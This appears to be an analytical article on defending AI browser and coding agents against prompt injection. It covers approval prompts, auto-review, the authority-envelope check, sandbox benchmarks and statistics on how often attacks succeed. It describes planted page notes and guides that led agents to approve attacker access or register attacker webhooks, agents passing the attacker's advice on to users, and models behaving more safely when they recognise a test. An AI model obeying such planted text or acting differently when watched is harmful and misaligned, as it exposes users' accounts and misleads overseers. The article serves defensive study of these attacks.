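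*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. A browser prompt that says only "click Continue" would have the same weakness.

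### What the vendors changed

OpenAI and Anthropic responded by sending most requests to a model instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

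According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, users can approve an action the reviewer denied, but the approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also ignores standing permissions broad enough to run any code, which many users had created to avoid prompts. The checker is designed never to approve sending secrets or private code outside, so users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

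Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

All this evidence comes from coding agents. People may judge approval prompts in a browser more accurately, because "pay $45 to this shop" may be easier to understand than a long shell command.

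### When the agent presses "Approve"

Many websites already have a confirmation step. When an outside app requests access to a user's account, the site shows a consent screen that names the app and asks the user to approve. But an agent working in the user's logged-in browser can also click the approve button.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested whether planted text could make an agent approve a request. The agents used the Browser Use framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, neither of which is among the strongest current models. In the first scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the work and recommended the "default positive option". The note linked to a consent screen on another origin, where an app called Billing Export Helper requested access to the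 user's account.

In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks listed in a guide. The guide included an instruction to register an attacker's web address as a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends data about new events. The account's billing data would then have gone to the attacker.

Without a defence, the agents completed the attacker's action in all 73 runs, 53 with the consent screen and 20 with the webhook. When Hossen replaced the planted note with a harmless one, the agents made no such request in any of 92 runs. In every consent run, the screen displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". Ten runs used a version that also asked the reader to review the details first, and the agent still approved the request.

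Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise access. The attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, which labelled the note as untrusted and used standard consent wording, the same instruction reduced the attack's success rate to 1 in 10. A developer who tested only the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated how well the instruction protects against the attack.

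The 100% rate depends on the models and the wording. With no defence, an earlier OpenAI model approved the request on the labelled pages in only 4 of 10 runs. It never approved the request when Hossen used a less direct note in small print. The agents also ran without the safeguards of a commercial browser product, such as Claude in Chrome's rule that it must ask before granting an authorisation.

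### Comparing the request with the task

Hossen's remedy moves the decision to the service that would grant access. Before the agent opens any page, the service receives an authority envelope, a list of the exact permissions that the user's task authorises. For the consent screen, each entry names an app, an account and the scope, meaning what the app may do there. If *E* is the envelope and *r* is the agent's request, the service accepts the request only if

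*r* ∈ *E*.

Planted text can change *r* but not *E*. A request for a summary authorises no access, so *E* is empty and the service refuses every grant. If the user asks the agent to give Billing Export Helper access to Billing Workspace, *E* contains that pair with the requested scope, and the service allows the grant.

The agents were just as easy to fool with this check in place. They sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs, sometimes more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In another 73 runs, the user's task did name the action, and the service allowed it every time.

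The exact account matters as well as the app. In one test, the user authorised access to Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and the service stopped it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference and sent no request in eight runs.

These results assume that the envelope is correct. Hossen's program for extracting one from the user's words recognised only two forms of request, and software that handled ordinary language would make mistakes. The test service also took the scope from the app's pending request, so a real envelope would have to specify the scope to stop an approved app from asking for too much access. When the user asks for setup work without naming an address, the check refuses even a legitimate webhook until the user supplies one.

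A real service would also need to know that an agent was controlling the session, and to receive the envelope through a channel that web pages can't write to. A company whose agents use its own applications could arrange both, but an independent coffee shop would need an agreed standard. With that standard, the shop's server could compare the delivery address in an order with the one the shopper authorised, which would stop the planted review from changing the address.

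In 49 of the 53 consent runs where the service blocked the approval, the agent's final answer still told the user to approve the access review, usually in the attacker's words from the planted note. A user who followed this advice would grant the access themselves. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that developers treat the agent's summary as if it contained page content.

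### A last barrier or a way to shift blame

The argument for asking the user to confirm an action is that some decisions are theirs to make. No policy or second model can establish with certainty that someone still wants to spend $45, and a payment or sent message may be irreversible. Meta's Rule of Two relies on supervision for agents that combine untrusted content, private data and the power to act. Despite its own testers' results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

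An approval prompt can make the user responsible for a decision they are in no position to make. When Atlas launched, Willison complained that its main defence appeared to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

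The critics have the stronger argument about frequent technical prompts. If 95% of testers approve a clearly dangerous command late in a session, approval is poor evidence that the user understood or wanted the action. But this doesn't show that approval is also unreliable when prompts are rare and ask about something the user knows.

For the coffee-maker order, one prompt before payment could show the user the machine, the total and the delivery address. Most people would recognise a wrong address if they read it. Fixed code should take these details from the order itself, because the agent's summary could repeat false details planted by the attacker. A prompt about the address leak should also show the data and where it would be sent, as OpenAI's warnings about unverified links do.

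Asking the user to confirm an action helps much less when web content has steered the agent's choice, as with approvals under SPIDES. The shopper asked the agent to choose to avoid reading the reviews, so their approval of the order shows only that they are willing to pay for the machine.

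## What the limits cost in usefulness

A sandbox can make an agent less useful in four ways:

- Tasks fail because the sandbox withholds a page, tool or permission that the agent needs. Examples are Prismata's loss of about one task in nine on clean pages and the features that Lockdown Mode turns off.
- The agent interrupts the user for approval. Label creep makes this worse the longer a session lasts.
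- The agent takes longer and uses more computing. ceLLMate's fixed checks add only a fraction of a second per page, but a system that consults extra models pays for every call.
- Site owners and administrators do extra work, such as writing sitemaps, labelling pages and deciding which apps to allow.

A developer can often reduce one of these burdens by increasing another. Suppose a sandbox refers every doubtful click in the coffee-maker order to the user. The order goes through if the user is at the screen to approve them all, at most a few interruptions, but fails if the user has gone to bed. The same sandbox has a benign utility of 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A utility figure therefore means little without the number of approvals, and neither number measures how long the shop spent labelling its pages.

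Some benchmarks combine task completion and rule-following in one score. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 web tasks and counts a task as complete only if the agent breaks none of the rules that apply to it. Three open agents scored on average less than two thirds of their ordinary completion rate. Those agents are old, and the score doesn't include the site owner's labour. It is still useful because an agent that breaks the rules gets no credit for finishing.

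### The MicroNet comparison

MicroNet, the benchmark that Zverev and colleagues built to test SPIDES, covers more of these losses in usefulness than most benchmarks do. It consists of 28 linked imitation websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Of its 56 benign tasks, 22 require the agent to carry information from one site to another. Without such tasks, a sandbox could block all movement between sites and appear to lose no usefulness.

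MicroNet also has 56 attacks. In half of them the attacker tries to make the agent take an unauthorised action, and in the other half the attacker tries to extract private data. The attacker may run a whole website, post on a trusted one, or control a frame such as an advertisement.

In 50 of the attacks, the planted text contains instructions. Once the model has read them, the test software replaces the model's next choice with a series of actions that would carry out the attack. The sandbox then has to stop those actions. The other six attacks plant false data, such as a wrong value for something the agent needs in its task. The model responds to these itself, because the researchers couldn't predict which questions it would ask about the data.

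Zverev and colleagues ran everything five times with each of five models. The table shows benign utility averaged over all 56 tasks, and its last row gives the range of attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 56.1% |
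| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 48.9% |
| Attack success rate | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 0% | 4.6–6.8% |

An agent using SOPGuard completed almost as many tasks as one with no defence, but more than half of the attacks succeeded because SOPGuard checks only data that crosses from one origin to another. With UCM, the task completion rate was 9 to 45 percentage points lower than with no defence. UCM blocked every planted instruction. Its only failures were against the six false-data attacks, which worked 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

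SPIDES blocked every attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, its task completion rate was 5 to 11 points lower than the undefended agent's. With Claude Opus 5.5, it was 9 points higher, because the provider's own safety classifiers often blocked the undefended agent when a task came with login details or phishing messages. SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model and so avoided some of the refusals. Developers shouldn't expect this gain elsewhere, because it comes from a problem with the undefended agent.

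UCM scored low partly because of the version tested. Its quarantined model could return a number or a choice from a list but never free text, and the agent never asked the user for anything. In Nikolić and colleagues' original design, the user can approve free text for the agent to read. Zverev and colleagues also tested a modified version, UCM+, whose quarantined model can return free text that stays hidden from the agent. UCM+ also blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with all five models.

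### Counting the approvals

The utility figures assume a user approved every request during the honest tasks. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard 0.22. Over twenty such tasks, a user would see about 37 prompts with SPIDES and about four with SOPGuard. Most of SPIDES's prompts probably come from the agent choosing to reveal hidden text, which it did one to three times per task on average.

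SOPGuard asks less often partly because it protects against less. To compare the systems on equal terms, Zverev and colleagues added approval prompts to each of the others until it gave the same guarantees as SPIDES. They then capped the number of approvals at *k* and measured

tasks completed with at most *k* approvals / tasks attempted.

With a cap of eight, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on all five models. It usually led at lower caps too.

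This comparison favours SPIDES, because the other systems were not designed to give its guarantees. SOPGuard doesn't record whether a stranger wrote a piece of text, so the team could only make it as strict as SPIDES by requiring approval for every consequential action once any untrusted content was in the context. Eight approvals is also a generous allowance for a small errand, since a shopper who has to approve eight steps of a coffee-maker order may save little effort by delegating it.

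SPIDES was tested on its own benchmark, although Zverev worked on both SPIDES and UCM, so the comparison wasn't simply against a rival. A larger concern is that every trusted site in MicroNet has correct labels. UCM used the same labels, so its ranking against SPIDES may hold up better on real sites than either system's scores. The 0% result also depends on an idealised user, since a real user who approved a single unsafe request could let an attack through.

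SOPGuard's 53.2–73.2%, on the other hand, is much worse than its users would probably experience, because current models refuse most planted instructions.

### Computing and labour

SPIDES roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. Zverev and colleagues estimated that each task cost $0.37 to $1.42 in model fees with SPIDES, depending on the model, and $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence. They priced all input at the full rate, but providers often discount text that a model has processed before, so actual bills would probably be lower in both cases.

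UCM averaged 8 to 34 calls to its quarantined model per task, compared with one to three for SPIDES. UCM makes more calls because its agent needs many narrow answers to learn what it could have learned from one paragraph.

MicroNet doesn't measure the labour of labelling the sites. Approvals and model calls recur with each order, but a shop can label the template for its reviews once, and the label then applies to every review and every agent that visits. The labour per order would be tiny for a large shop, but a small shop that sees a few agents a month might never earn back what it spent on labelling. Either way, the shopper would be the main beneficiary.

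Users also have to list the sites they trust. Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from a public database of reputable sites, which saves effort but carries over any errors in the database.

### How tests can flatter a defence

*Harness Matters* (2026) uses a follow-up test to separate attacks that an agent resisted from those it was unable to carry out. When an attack fails, the researchers give the agent a legitimate task that needs the same interaction, and they count the failure as a successful defence only if the agent can complete that task. Suppose an attack that tries to change a delivery address fails in 90 of 100 runs. If the agent can edit an address form in only 30 of the 90 follow-up tests, the other 60 failures are not evidence of safety.

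Fixed sets of attacks also make defences look better than they are, as Nasr and colleagues showed by revising their attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) cites further research in which attackers who could inspect the system's internals succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight agent defences they tried.

*AutoPI* adds that revising attacks is not enough if they all rely on the same technique. A defence might withstand a thousand versions of a fake system message without ever being tested against a false invoice.

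This problem affects some sandboxes more than others. Rewording an attack doesn't affect a list of allowed addresses. It also doesn't change the results of MicroNet's 50 instruction attacks, because the test software supplies the harmful actions directly. The six false-data attacks are a fixed set, however, and UCM might do worse against an attacker who kept improving them.

### Models that notice the test

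A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that results may not carry over to real use if a model acts on this awareness. Some evaluation awareness may be unavoidable, because a high-stakes task that nobody currently gives to models can look like a test just by being unusual.

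*WARP* (Li, Chew and colleagues, 2026) measured how often browser agents recognize that they are being tested. It covers 4,608 runs of six leading models on four injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP. When asked what each run was for, the models identified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. On three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned being tested without being asked.

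The team then told the models that they were being tested, which lowered the attack success rate on the DoomArena benchmark by 10.9 percentage points. Adding a sentence of the same length that didn't mention testing had no such effect. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested reduces the measured rate.

Li and colleagues also built a more realistic benchmark of 50 tasks, on which 80.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP for the same models. Awareness probably explains only part of this difference, because the team also designed the new attacks to be harder to resist.

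If a model behaves well because it has noticed that it is being tested, an agent with no sandbox looks safer than it is, and the sandbox seems to add less protection than it does. A limit enforced by fixed code works the same whether or not the model notices the test, so test awareness casts more doubt on measurements of the model's own resistance to attacks. Those measurements are the main evidence for the view that better models will make strict limits unnecessary.

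### Whether better models make strict limits unnecessary

The objection to these limits has gained support in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If instructions planted in web pages almost never work, a shopper may reasonably object to losing features or having to approve clicks to guard against them.

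The figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic used scenarios in which the agent was certain to see the planted text, and professional testers wrote the attacks. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. The rates below are for models using extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
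|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is a great improvement on Opus 4.8, but the zero is for Opus 5 in auto mode, where one set of checks scans incoming pages and another blocks dangerous actions. Without those checks, attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in 11 scenarios. The result therefore supports combining a resistant model with outside checks. It shows that such checks can stop this set of attacks without being strict, deterministic limits, but it doesn't show that the model needs no outside limits.

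More capable models aren't always more resistant to attack. Without safeguards, switching from Sonnet 5 to the more powerful Mythos 5 would have raised the number of breached scenarios from 9 to 71. An operator who relies on the model alone has to retest after every change of model, whereas a list of allowed addresses keeps working.

Anthropic gives reasons to think its tests are harsher than real life. Attackers on the open web usually can't practise against the exact task an agent is doing, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. But Anthropic published the card before running its usual bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the newest model directly. Opus 5's outputs expressed suspicion of a test less often than those of the other three models in the table. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation for its low rate, although a model's suspicion may not appear in its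 output.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. A shopper who pasted a seller's message into the chat would be exposed. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved too, so OpenAI's worry that a resistant model won't always be affordable may become less important.

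A good result in one setting may not apply in another. VentureBeat reported that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, that chance was still 57.1%.

### What happens over a thousand attempts

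In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. This sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 1,000, this is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

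or 99.3%. The attacker passes even odds after 139 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that recognises one fake shipping notice will probably recognise the next, so repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's measurements show the difference. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an older version of the test, and the others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

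| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% after 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% after 15 |

The successful browser attacks were clustered in the same way. Without safeguards, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If these successes had been independent, they would have been spread over about 40 scenarios, but they fell in only 11. Because Opus 5 was safe in most scenarios and quite easy to attack in a few, an attacker does better to look for a weak scenario than to repeat a failed attack.

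The 99.3% is therefore too high for one person who keeps trying variations of the same trick on the same agent. It is more accurate when the attempts differ, for example when many attackers with different ideas target many agents doing different tasks.

The average number of victims doesn't depend on independence at all. If 1,000 shoppers' agents read a planted review and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect

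1,000 × 0.005 = 5 victims.

Clustering changes only how they are distributed. The review might catch nobody in one month and twenty people in another.

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 1,290 failed attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode, that limit is about 0.23%. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. The true limit is higher, because Anthropic made ten related attempts at each scenario. The true rate could also be far lower, since a test of this size can't distinguish a system that fails once in 500 attacks from one that fails once in a million.

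### When a low rate is acceptable

Willison (2026) accepts that training has made injections much harder to carry out. But in June, after a report of 6,000 failed attempts, he advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that a 1% success rate for attacks was still a meaningful risk.

A low attack success rate matters more when the attacker stands to gain more and the user can't undo the damage. Suppose one order in 1,000 meets a planted attack and 0.5% of those attacks succeed. On average, one order in 200,000 then goes wrong. If the worst outcome is a $45 coffee maker sent to the wrong house, the expected loss is about a fiftieth of a cent per order, and many shops would refund the money. Few shoppers would accept an extra prompt on each order to avoid that. If the agent can also reach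 a bank account holding $10,000, the expected loss rises to 5 cents per order.

Either amount is less than the 20 cents or more that SPIDES added to a task in model costs. But the rate of one order in 1,000 encountering an attack is a guess, and it wouldn't stay constant. Attackers plant more malicious text where it pays, and at one order in 100, the expected loss for the bank account would be 50 cents. The average also hides the fact that one person bears the entire $10,000 loss.

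Keeping the bank account out of the agent's reach adds much less overhead than SPIDES. A separate browser profile logged in only to the shop needs no extra model calls, no approvals and no labels from the shop, and limits the damage even if every injection succeeds. A low attack success rate is then easier to accept, because the worst an attack can do is place a bad order rather than empty the bank account.

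A shopper can sensibly ignore a one in 200,000 chance of being harmed on a single order. But if customers of the company that runs the agent place ten million orders a month, the company should expect about 50 victims a month.
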